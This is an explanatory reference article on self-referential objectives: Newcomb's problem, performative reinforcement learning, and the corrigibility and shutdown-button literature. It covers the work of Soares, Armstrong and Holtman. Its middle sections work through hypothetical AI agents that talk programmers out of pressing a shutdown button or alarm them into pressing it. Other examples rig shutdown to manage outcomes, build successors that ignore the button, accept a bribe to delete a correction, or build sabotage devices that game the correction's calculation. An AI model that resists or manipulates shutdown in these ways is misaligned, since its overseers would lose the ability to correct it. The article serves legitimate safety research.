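# Objectives that refer to an agent's own predictions of its future behavior

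## What is an objective that refers to the agent's own future behavior?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its objective is the standard it uses to rank possible results. Most objectives concern only the world outside the agent, such as the money in an account or the time a journey takes. Some also depend on what the agent expects itself to do. A person who hates falling short of her own expectations has an objective of this kind, and so do some AIs whose design is meant to make them accept a shutdown button.

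An objective that refers to the agent's own future behavior is circular. The best action depends on what the agent predicts it will do, and the correct prediction depends on what it does. Sometimes exactly one prediction comes true when the agent takes the best action given that prediction. Sometimes several do, and sometimes none does unless the agent chooses partly at random. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names, but a few terms are enough to describe their versions of it.

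### The basic terms

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should carry the umbrella because 5 is greater than 4. This calculation doesn't use the walker's prediction of whether he will carry it.

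A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a mixed policy randomizes. For choices made over time, researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) also use the Q-value, which is the expected future reward of taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards.

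A fixed point is a value that a procedure returns unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add one" turns 2 into 2 and changes every other number. Below, the procedure takes a self-prediction, meaning the probabilities an agent assigns to its own future actions, and a fixed point is a self-prediction that is accurate when the agent acts on it.

### Why ordinary planning escapes the circle

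An agent that plans more than one step ahead has to predict its own later steps. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. The left road leads to a reward of 3. The right road leads to a second fork, where one branch has a reward of 5 and the other has nothing. The Q-value of turning right is 5 under a policy that then takes the good branch and 0 under a policy that takes the empty one, so the robot has to predict which branch it would take in order to decide whether to turn right.

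The forecast is harmless because 5 is better than 0 at the second fork, whatever the robot expected earlier. The robot can therefore use backward induction, solving the last choice first and then making the earlier choice by comparing 5 with 3.

Many tasks have no last step to start from. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the standard method for these tasks. The agent starts with any guess at the Q-values, then repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the best action in the next situation. The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds. The replacement leaves exactly one set of Q-values unchanged, and that set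 belongs to the best policy. Ordinary planning therefore also has a fixed point, but it is unique and the method converges to it from any starting guess.

The guarantee requires that rewards and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the situation and the action. Suppose instead that the reward on the robot's good branch shrinks the more confidently the robot expected, at the first fork, to take that branch. The last choice then can't be worked out on its own, because it depends on the earlier expectation, which must correctly predict that same choice.

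### Two ways for a prediction to get in

In the altered robot example, the prediction is part of the agent's own objective, and this reference calls it a self-prediction term. Economists have studied people with objectives like this. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, considers a basketball player recovering from knee surgery who has to decide how hard to train. She enjoys looking forward to playing again, and she will feel let down if she does not reach the form she expected. She therefore cares about her expectations, which are partly about her own effort. Kőszegi points out that backward induction cannot handle such a case, and instead requires internal consistency, meaning that what the player does, given what she expected, has to match what she expected.

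The prediction can also be made by others in the agent's environment, who then act on it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose makers want it to be fast and safe. They could test it by having it choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers would not know which it had chosen, and careful driving would presumably do better. The makers then sell many careful cars. Other drivers learn that these cars always yield and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than in the test and some of the safety gain disappears. The drivers are reacting to what they have learned about the car's policy, not to anything it does on a particular day.

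The two cases look alike mathematically, since in both the payoff of an action depends on the action and on a prediction. They differ in the reason for assuming that the prediction is right. For the cars, the reason is the experience of the other drivers, while for a self-prediction term it is the agent's knowledge of itself. Kőszegi concedes that correct expectations are a strong assumption, but defends it on the grounds that the agent has to predict only its own behavior, whereas the usual equilibrium concepts of game theory require people to predict one another.

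### The common form

Take an agent with two actions, A and B, and write p for the predicted probability that it takes A. The circle then becomes a procedure:

1. Take some value of p as given.
2. Work out what A and B would each pay at that p.
3. Pick the action that pays more. If they tie, any mixture of the two is equally good.
4. Read off the probability of A that results, which is what p should have been.

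A solution is a value of p that, when used in the first step, can come out of the fourth unchanged. In larger problems, p is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation, but the definition of a solution is the same.

A policy that solves the circle does not necessarily do well. If an agent's policy is p and the prediction is correct, its expected payoff is p times the payoff of A plus (1 − p) times the payoff of B. The table gives the solutions and this expected payoff for three small objectives that the rest of this reference uses repeatedly.

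| Objective | Payoffs at prediction p | Solutions | Worth | Earned by policy p, correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | A pays 1 − p, B pays p | p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 2p(1 − p) |
| Conforming | A pays 2p, B pays 1 − p | p = 0, 1/3, 1 | 1, 2/3, 2 | 2p² + (1 − p)² |
| Newcomb (p = probability of one box) | one box pays 10p, two boxes pay 5 + 10p | p = 0 | 5 | 5 + 5p |

### The contrarian objective

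Here the agent gains by doing what it did not expect. If it is sure that it will take A, then p = 1, A yields 0 and B yields 1, so it takes B and its prediction is wrong. Likewise, if it is sure that it will take B, it takes A. More generally, B is the better action whenever p is above 1/2, and A is better whenever p is below 1/2, so no confident prediction can come true.

At p = 1/2 both actions have a value of 1/2, so the agent loses nothing by choosing between them with a fair coin, and doing so makes its prediction correct. This is also the best the agent can do, since 2p(1 − p) reaches its maximum at p = 1/2. The solution is a little fragile, though, because every mixture of the two actions is equally good at a tie, and the agent has no incentive to choose the even one. An agent that always broke ties in favor of A would make its own prediction wrong.

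This case is less artificial than it looks, since a game in the economics literature has the same structure. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) surveys games in which people's utility depends on beliefs. In one of them, the first player can choose a deal that lets the second player divide 10 units of money. She can either keep 9 and give him 1, or give him 9 and keep 1. She likes to answer kindness with kindness. If he expected her to keep 9, choosing the deal was generous, so she would rather give him 9. If he expected her to give him 9, choosing the deal was greedy, so she would rather keep 9. If she cares enough about reciprocity, she won't want to follow either plan once he foresees it.

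### The conforming objective

Now the agent gains by doing what it predicted. At p = 1, the reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, so it takes A. At p = 0, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it takes B. Both predictions come true. The third solution is where the two rewards are equal. Solving 2p = 1 − p gives p = 1/3, where each action has a reward of 2/3.

The three solutions are worth 1, 2/3 and 2, so consistency alone is a poor guide to value. The mixed solution is the worst policy available, because a correctly predicted agent earns 2p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/3. Bell and colleagues get the same three solutions from a coordination game in which the agent's opponent draws actions from the agent's own policy. Each player receives 2 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match.

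### Newcomb's problem

The third objective comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

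Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected result, which here is taking both boxes. The agent can no longer change what is in the opaque box, so taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed, which here means taking one box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent who is 95% confident that the predictor is right. For this agent, the expected payoff is 950,000 from taking one box and 51,000 from taking both.

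Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT formally. EDT maximizes E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases in which the agent actually does a. CDT maximizes E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the action to a. These quantities are equal when the action's effect on the outcome is the only link between the two. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor provides another link, so the quantities can differ.

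Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to dismiss. People who take one box nearly always leave rich, and the agent's only aim was money. In favor of taking both, the same textbook describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both, and it seems odd to ignore her advice when the agent already knows what it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor looks, but still irrational to take only one when the time comes to choose. After more than fifty years there is no consensus.

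Bell and colleagues turn the story into an objective with small numbers. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the predicted probability that the agent takes only that box. The expected reward is then 10p for taking one box and 5 + 10p for taking both. This predictor responds to the agent's whole policy, whereas in most tellings the predictor guesses the act itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI because anyone with a program's source code may be able to work out how it randomizes.

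Taking both boxes yields exactly 5 more than taking one at every p. The third step of the procedure therefore always returns two boxes, and the only solution is p = 0, where the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 5. But an agent with policy p gets p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, which rises to 10 at p = 1. The best policy, p = 1, is not consistent, because an agent that the predictor expects to take one box could always get 5 more by taking both.

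The second step of the procedure produces this result because it holds the prediction fixed while comparing the actions, as CDT does. Under EDT, the prediction varies with the action, so the agent compares 10 with 5 and takes one box. Anyone who defines a solution as a self-reproducing prediction has therefore adopted CDT's way of comparing actions, perhaps without meaning to.

The same thing can happen without a predictor. Kőszegi describes a dieter who would like to show perfect self-control but would splurge a little if she expected to show it. She realizes this, so she cannot honestly expect perfect self-control, and she may be worse off both beforehand and afterward.

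### Three questions

The contrarian objective has a solution only because the agent can randomize. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies the same problem, that a solution may not exist, in systems that change the behavior they learn from, such as those that recommend products or route traffic. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about. Without limits on how sharply the environment reacts, there may be no deterministic policy that is performatively stable. Fixed-point theorems give conditions under which a solution is certain to exist.

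The conforming objective can have more than one solution, and the agent may not end up in the one it prefers. Kőszegi gives the example of a person whose pessimism about her life makes her too listless to study or exercise, so the pessimism proves correct. Optimism would also have proved correct, because it would have given her the energy to do both. She may much prefer the optimistic solution, but she cannot simply choose it, because her expectations are already set by the time she acts.

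The Newcomb objective leaves open whether its solution is a good one. Performative learning has a gap similar to the one between 5 and 10. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stable policies as suboptimal and looks instead for the policy that earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it is still best assuming the agent has chosen it, and they disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable when one that isn't would earn twice as much.

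## How did the problem arise in designing an AI that accepts shutdown?

Programmers can correct most faulty software by stopping it and rewriting it. A capable enough AI might resist this, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running and keeps that goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to write an objective that would give an AI no reason to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Their objective includes a prediction of what the agent will do after someone presses its shutdown button, so it has the circularity described above.

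Punishing an agent for deceiving its programmers, a more obvious approach, would still leave it with a reason to look for ways of changing their minds that the definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooler next to the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to manipulate its programmers. They used shutdown as a small test case and did not expect real AIs to have literal shutdown buttons.

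### Three steps and five requirements

Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁. It might start a job, build a machine or talk to its programmers.
2. The programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The first action can affect how likely they are to press it.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂, such as shutting down or carrying on.

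The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal utility, N, is their first attempt at stating what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, S, rewards a safe stop. The task is to combine N and S into one utility function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
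3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes N.

Soares and colleagues take S as given but admit that this is unrealistic. For example, an AI constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of all its heavy machinery at once. A later paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), asks for shutdown only in specified circumstances. It also drops the third requirement, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

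### Joining the two utilities

The simplest combination sets U equal to N if nobody presses the button and to S if somebody does. This gets the second action right but can distort the first, because the agent can compare the two cases and act to bring about the one worth more.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agent gets utility c for shutting down after the programmers press the button. If it leaves them alone, its work is worth 10 and they press the button with probability 0.5. It could instead talk them out of pressing it, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either action takes time, which reduces the value of its work to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each first action.

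| Utility of shutting down (c) | Leave them alone | Talk them out of it | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When c is 0, the agent gives up some of its work to keep its button from being pressed, and when c is 20, it gives up the same amount to get the button pressed. The second mistake may be more dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that, however much work the agent must give up for such a manipulation, it will do so if c is low enough or high enough. In the example, the agent leaves the programmers alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range narrows toward the single value 10 as manipulation requires giving up less work.

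The designers could therefore set c to 10, which is what the agent can get without a press. But they would have to know that amount in advance, and it would have to stay the same. An agent that later won a lottery would expect more than 10 from carrying on and again have a reason to protect itself from the button.

### The correction term

A correction that changes with the agent's prospects avoids this problem. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An AI with ordinary goals would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility so that an explosion is worth as much to it as no explosion. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the detonator, and nobody needs to understand its other goals to make the adjustment.

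In the three-step model, Soares and colleagues leave U equal to N if there is no press. If there is one, they set U equal to S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[N | no press, a₁] − E[S | press, a₁].

The first term is the average normal utility over the cases where the agent has taken a₁ and nobody presses the button. It credits the agent with what it would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second term is the average shutdown utility over the cases with a press. Subtracting it removes what the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press either.

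In the example, leaving the programmers alone gives f = 10 − c. After a press the agent gets c + (10 − c) = 10, the same as without one. Either manipulation is worth 9 with or without a press, so leaving the programmers alone is best whatever the values of c and the probability of a press. More generally, the agent won't give up any expected normal utility to change the chance of a press. When it chooses a₁, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes N and believes that nobody will press the button.

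### Why the circle dissolves

The term E[S | press, a₁] is a self-prediction because it depends on what the agent will do after a press. The agent chooses its second action to maximize U, but after a press, U includes f, which itself includes a prediction of that action. Soares and colleagues point out that it is not obvious how to define f without circularity.

Suppose that, after a press, S is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it refuses, and that its work would otherwise have been worth 10. If the agent predicts that it will shut down with probability p, the correction f is 10 − p. Shutting down gives the agent 1 + f = 11 − p, and refusing gives it 10 − p. Shutting down is better by 1 at every p, so the only self-prediction that comes true is p = 1. The correction is then 9, and the agent gets 10, the same as it would have had without a press.

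This works because f depends on the first action but not on the second. When the agent chooses a₂, the correction adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best. The agent can therefore find its second action by maximizing S alone, use the result to calculate f, and then choose its first action. This is backward induction, as with the delivery robot at the fork. Ties don't cause a problem, because second actions that tie for the highest S give the same f.

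The self-prediction still has to be accurate for the agent to be indifferent to the button. If the agent in the example wrongly expected to refuse to shut down, its correction would be 10. It would still shut down after a press, but it would get 11 for doing so and only 10 without a press, so it would gain by causing the button to be pressed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a correction that explicitly refers to the agent's own policy. Their agent should maximize one reward until a certain time and a different reward afterward. Just after the switch, it receives the correction as a one-time reward, equal to the most it could still have earned under the old reward minus what its own policy will earn under the new one.

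One example is a robot that works at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to visitors it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people with wristbands. A robot that maximizes the sum of its rewards gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to visitors who look old enough. Adding a compensating reward that cancels what the robot expects to earn from serving drinks makes it go back to judging by looks at the door, and it still serves anyone with a wristband later. The compensating reward depends on a prediction of what the robot will do at the bar, but the robot's choices there come too late to change that reward.

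### When the payoffs vary with the forecast

In this example, made up for this reference, the advantage of shutting down depends on the prediction. Let p again be the predicted probability that the agent shuts down after a press. Suppose the designers think a reluctant agent needs a larger reward, so they set the reward for shutting down to 1 − p, the predicted probability of refusing. Refusing works better when nobody has prepared for it, so its reward is p, the predicted probability of shutting down.

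This is the contrarian objective with new labels, so the only consistent agent obeys half the time.

Adding the same bonus to both actions would change nothing. Adding a bonus of b only for shutting down moves the solution to p = (1 + b)/2, so with a bonus of 0.5 the agent obeys three times out of four. Full obedience is consistent only if the bonus is at least 1. A much smaller bonus is enough if designers first make the two actions equally rewarding at every prediction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does roughly this for accepting and refusing changes to an AI's goal.

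### Managing the news

The correction term is well defined, but it does not meet every requirement on the list. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] rises to 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction raises the agent's utility to 10. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

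The coin still lands tails half the time, and the arm only changes which cases count as cases without a press. If heads had a probability of 1 in 1,000, watching would be worth 0.01, but building the arm would still be worth 10. Such an agent might take gambles with very poor odds and arrange its own shutdown after every result except the best one.

An agent that can't reach its button could commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that the programmers press the button. It would also gain by removing anything that leads to a press after good news, including the programmers' habits. The correction therefore violates the second and third requirements after all. The earlier result ruled out only manipulation that lowers the expected normal utility if the button isn't pressed, whereas the arm raises it. *All the indifference designs* describes the general pattern. If the agent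 can make a condition less likely while making the reward under that condition much larger, it will do so, because its calculation ignores the fall in probability.

This reminded Soares and colleagues of EDT, which critics fault for recommending that people manage the news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but leave the details to future work. In the coin example, a counterfactual calculation would use what the agent would have got after tails if the arm had failed to press the button, which is nothing. The correction would therefore bring the agent's utility after tails only to 0, and the arm would be worth 5, no more than watching.

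Armstrong's original proposal already made this kind of comparison. It pairs worlds that have the same history up to the event, so it would compare a shutdown after tails with no shutdown after tails. This works only if the agent can't influence the event's probability, and Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) sends the signal to change goals through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, and bases the correction on what would happen if the signal were blocked. *The best value indifference method so far* calls such a causal counterfactual unbiased and finds that the agent can influence the conditional version.

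Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to the concert, where human staff check the identity cards of a random 1% of visitors. If the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those visitors and their real ages, handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase its reward at the bar.

An agent with one of these designs plans for the case in which the signal fails, so it acts as if it believed the signal would fail. Soares and colleagues warn that it will take bad gambles as a result. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* formalizes this problem by proving that no agent can robustly combine sensible betting with a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown.

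### Successors that ignore the button

Counterfactual reasoning does not obviously help with the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control the heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but this would take a little extra time.

Suppose the project is worth 10 without the stopping routine and 9.99 with it, and that after a press S is −1,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop. Without the routine, f is 10 + 1,000, so the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press. With the routine, it gets 9.99. The agent therefore leaves the routine out, and it would do so however small the gain and however much harm the machines would do. The term f removes any reason to cause a press, but it also cancels the loss in S when the agent damages its own ability to shut down.

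Soares and colleagues think this will be harder to fix than the coin problem, because the refund is central to how the correction works. They also see a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that maximized only N before a press would also leave out the routine, so an agent that includes it must be acting on something besides N. The designers also can't tell the agent to keep its successors obedient above all else, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

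*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar weakness in a different model, in which a robot learns its human partner's goals by interacting with her. In one simple version of utility indifference, the robot's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would otherwise have expected from that point on. This does not necessarily stop it from avoiding situations where it has a working shutdown button, or from turning itself into an agent without one. Armstrong (2015) acknowledges that an indifferent agent could create helpers that lack its willingness to change, but suggests that a small adjustment may solve the problem.

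### A correction for every history

In the three-step model, the programmers can press the button at only one moment. Over a longer run, the agent's prospects change with every action and observation, so a correction that balances at the start may soon be wrong. Soares and colleagues note that f then needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations so far. Two possible actions and two possible observations at each step produce more than a million such histories after ten steps, so the designers need a rule for calculating the correction.

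Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, gives a proof that also covers several agents. Whenever the rewards change, each agent receives its expected future reward under the old rewards minus that under the new ones, assuming the best behavior for each set of rewards. The proof starts at the last step, where there are no future rewards left to correct for, and works backward.

The example is a race between two self-driving cars on an icy track. The second car has a 40% chance of winning, but it can force the first onto the ice, where human controllers will brake the first car remotely. That would raise the second car's expected reward from 0.4 to 1, so the rule deducts 0.6 from the second car's reward. The first car's expected reward would fall from 0.6 to 0, so the rule adds 0.6 to its reward, and neither car gains or loses from the maneuver.

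In a comment on Armstrong's post, Davidmanheim asked whether anyone can calculate such corrections reliably if the best policy can change with the reward being calculated. For a single agent this is possible in principle, because the rule uses the best policies for the uncorrected rewards, which can be found without the correction. With several agents, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, and there may be several consistent combinations, as with the conforming objective. Armstrong does not say which combination to use, and requires only that each agent can work out its own best policy.

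### Holtman's correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) constructs a correction for an agent that could also alter its own reward function, and proves results about it. The running example is an AI in charge of a car factory. The AI gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. At each step the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it does not lobby, they press it after six steps. In simulations, an agent without a correction lobbies for a delay whenever lobbying has any effect.

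The correction is a single payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(N) − V(S).

V(N) is what an agent with the normal reward could expect to receive from then on, and V(S) is the same for an agent with the shutdown reward. Both are calculated from the current state of the world, which in Holtman's model includes a complete record of the past, so the formula gives a different correction for every history. Neither value refers to the corrected reward, so the definition is not circular. With this correction, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, without lobbying at any of the five levels of influence shown.

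The main proof has three parts, which are easiest to follow backward in time:

1. After the press, the payment is in the past and only the shutdown reward remains, so the agent acts on that.
2. At the moment of the press, the payment is the same for every available action, so the agent again chooses as the shutdown reward dictates. Its expected total is V(S) + V(N) − V(S) = V(N).
3. Before the press, the agent looks ahead and finds that a press would be worth V(N), exactly what carrying on would be worth. It therefore acts as if only the normal reward existed.

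The formula avoids a gap in the earlier version because it doesn't condition on nobody pressing the button. If the agent is certain of a press, the average over cases without one is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Armstrong noticed this danger in 2010, and Holtman's simulated agent is routinely certain that the button will be pressed in the next step.

The new formula also does better in the coin example. Holtman offers the agent a gamble that produces 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with a correction like Soares and colleagues' gambles even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent never gambles when the chance is below 50%, but above 50% it takes the gamble with the arm, because it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Holtman proposes making such arms expensive to build and leaving the agent a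 way to gamble without one.

### What the proof assumes

Holtman makes three assumptions. The first is that agents with the corrected, normal and shutdown rewards always choose an action that preserves their reward function. The second is that each reward function gives an event the same score whichever of the three reward functions the agent is running. The third is that the rest of the world responds the same way to all three agents.

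The first assumption fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

The third assumption rules out anything that reads the agent's program and reacts to which reward it finds there, as Newcomb's predictor might. Holtman found that the agent could benefit by breaking this assumption. It could build a device that sabotages electric car production only if it detects the pure shutdown reward inside the agent. The device never goes off in reality, because the agent still contains the corrected reward, but it would go off in the imagined case used to calculate V(S). This lowers V(S), and since the formula subtracts V(S), the agent's reward goes up. An improved version calculates both values as if the agent still contained the corrected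 reward, and needs only the first assumption.

Holtman also disputes part of the earlier finding about successors. Soares and colleagues treat the utility function as outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In Holtman's model it is part of the world, and the agent has a reason to protect its shutdown reward. The payment subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown reward would earn, so an agent with a damaged one would earn less than the amount subtracted.

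The same reasoning doesn't extend to helpers, such as a second assembly line. The corrected agent is still indifferent between building one that stops when signaled and one that doesn't. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with the shutdown reward could no longer earn a set minimum. This serves a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs for a successful shutdown. The penalty makes the agent choose the line that stops when signaled, but it doesn't cover a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on advanced agents preferring helpers they can control, as he expects they will.

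Holtman concludes that the agent meets all six requirements under these conditions, but the exact proofs cover only the first and fifth. The second and third also depend on engineering that makes the button hard to tamper with, and on a normal reward that gives the agent no separate reason to tamper with it. Holtman also reports a later finding that an agent can provably meet all six requirements and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

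## Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

The shutdown corrections use a forecast of what the agent will do later, after a press. In the contrarian, conforming and Newcomb objectives, p is instead the probability of the action the agent is choosing now. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can have such a probability. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in 1977, and Levi (2007) defends it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Levi accepts that onlookers can assign probabilities to an agent's choices, and that the agent can assign them to its own choices at other times. He objects only to the agent assigning probabilities to the options it is currently deciding between.

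### Betting on one's own act

Levi and Spohn start from a standard way of measuring an agent's probability for an event, by finding the price at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200 if the event happens, the agent's probability is 0.45.

Suppose the agent prefers *a* to *b*, even slightly, and someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if the agent does *a*. The agent can buy the bet, do *a* and collect the 1, so it has no reason to refuse any price up to 1. The agent's fair price for the bet is therefore 1, which would make it certain that it will do *a*. But on Levi's view, an agent that is certain it won't do *b* no longer has *b* as an option. The only options left would then be the ones a theory of rational choice recommends, so the theory would have nothing to rule out.

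Spohn's version of the argument is that the odds of a bet on the agent's own choice don't determine whether the agent accepts it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs this with an agent that prefers B to A but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. The agent accepts a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because the gain is 5, but refuses one that costs 4 and pays 6, because the gain is only 2. Both bets cost two-thirds of their payout, so an agent with a settled probability for A should treat them alike.

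Both arguments equate a probability with the fair price of a bet. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects this. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure, but that doesn't show that there was no probability to measure.

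Rabinowicz also questions Levi's step from the package to the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if they might not change lanes. Likewise, an agent that isn't sure it will do *a* should not pay the full price for a bet on *a*. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the package, so it has nothing to doubt. That seems right for an agent that has finished comparing its options, but deliberation comes earlier. As Hájek points out, an agent can be sure that it will choose the best option while still working out which one that is.

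Levi concedes that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its present options, but he thinks these probabilities are useless for deliberation and that the agent must not use them to calculate the value of its options. A self-prediction term in an objective uses them for that purpose, so anyone who includes one has to reject Levi's rule.

### What a gap in the probabilities would cost

An agent that refuses to assign these probabilities has to give up others too. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. He would also have to drop these probabilities when he started deliberating and restore them when he stopped, which is not how evidence normally changes a person's mind.

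Rabinowicz notes that an agent's other beliefs can force a probability on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent facing Newcomb's problem believes two things about the predictor. Whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 90% chance that the predictor forecast it, and whichever forecast the predictor made, there is a 90% chance that it is right. Write p for the probability that the agent takes one box and q for the probability that the predictor forecast this. Then

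q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) and p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

The only solution is p = q = 1/2. An agent that wants to avoid assigning a probability to its own act has to drop one of its beliefs about the predictor. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires only the first of those beliefs.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes the philosopher James Joyce's view that free choice depends on beliefs about one's own acts. An agent begins unsure whether it will decide on A. As it finds reasons for A, it becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and when it is certain, it has decided. Becoming more confident of good weather because one has reasons to want it would be wishful thinking, but becoming certain of a decision brings the decision about, so the belief creates its own evidence. The agent can therefore set aside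 what its past record suggests it will do.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009), the probabilities an agent assigns to its acts while it is still deliberating are predictions of what it will do. They rest on the assumptions that the agent's motive for an act grows stronger when it finds the act better than the agent's current prospects, that its present motives are a guide to its final ones, and that it tends to act on its final motives.

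Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. On an older view, which they trace to Frank Ramsey, beliefs must be based on evidence, so a growing inclination to do something is an intention, not a belief. Joyce counts the same inclination as an unusual kind of belief. Both sides agree that an agent who is still choosing need not fit this inclination to the evidence about its past behavior. Liu and Price add that an exception to Levi's thesis is easy to construct. A phone assistant could estimate the odds of its owner's next act from his purchases and restaurant bookings, and one could count owner and phone as a single agent.

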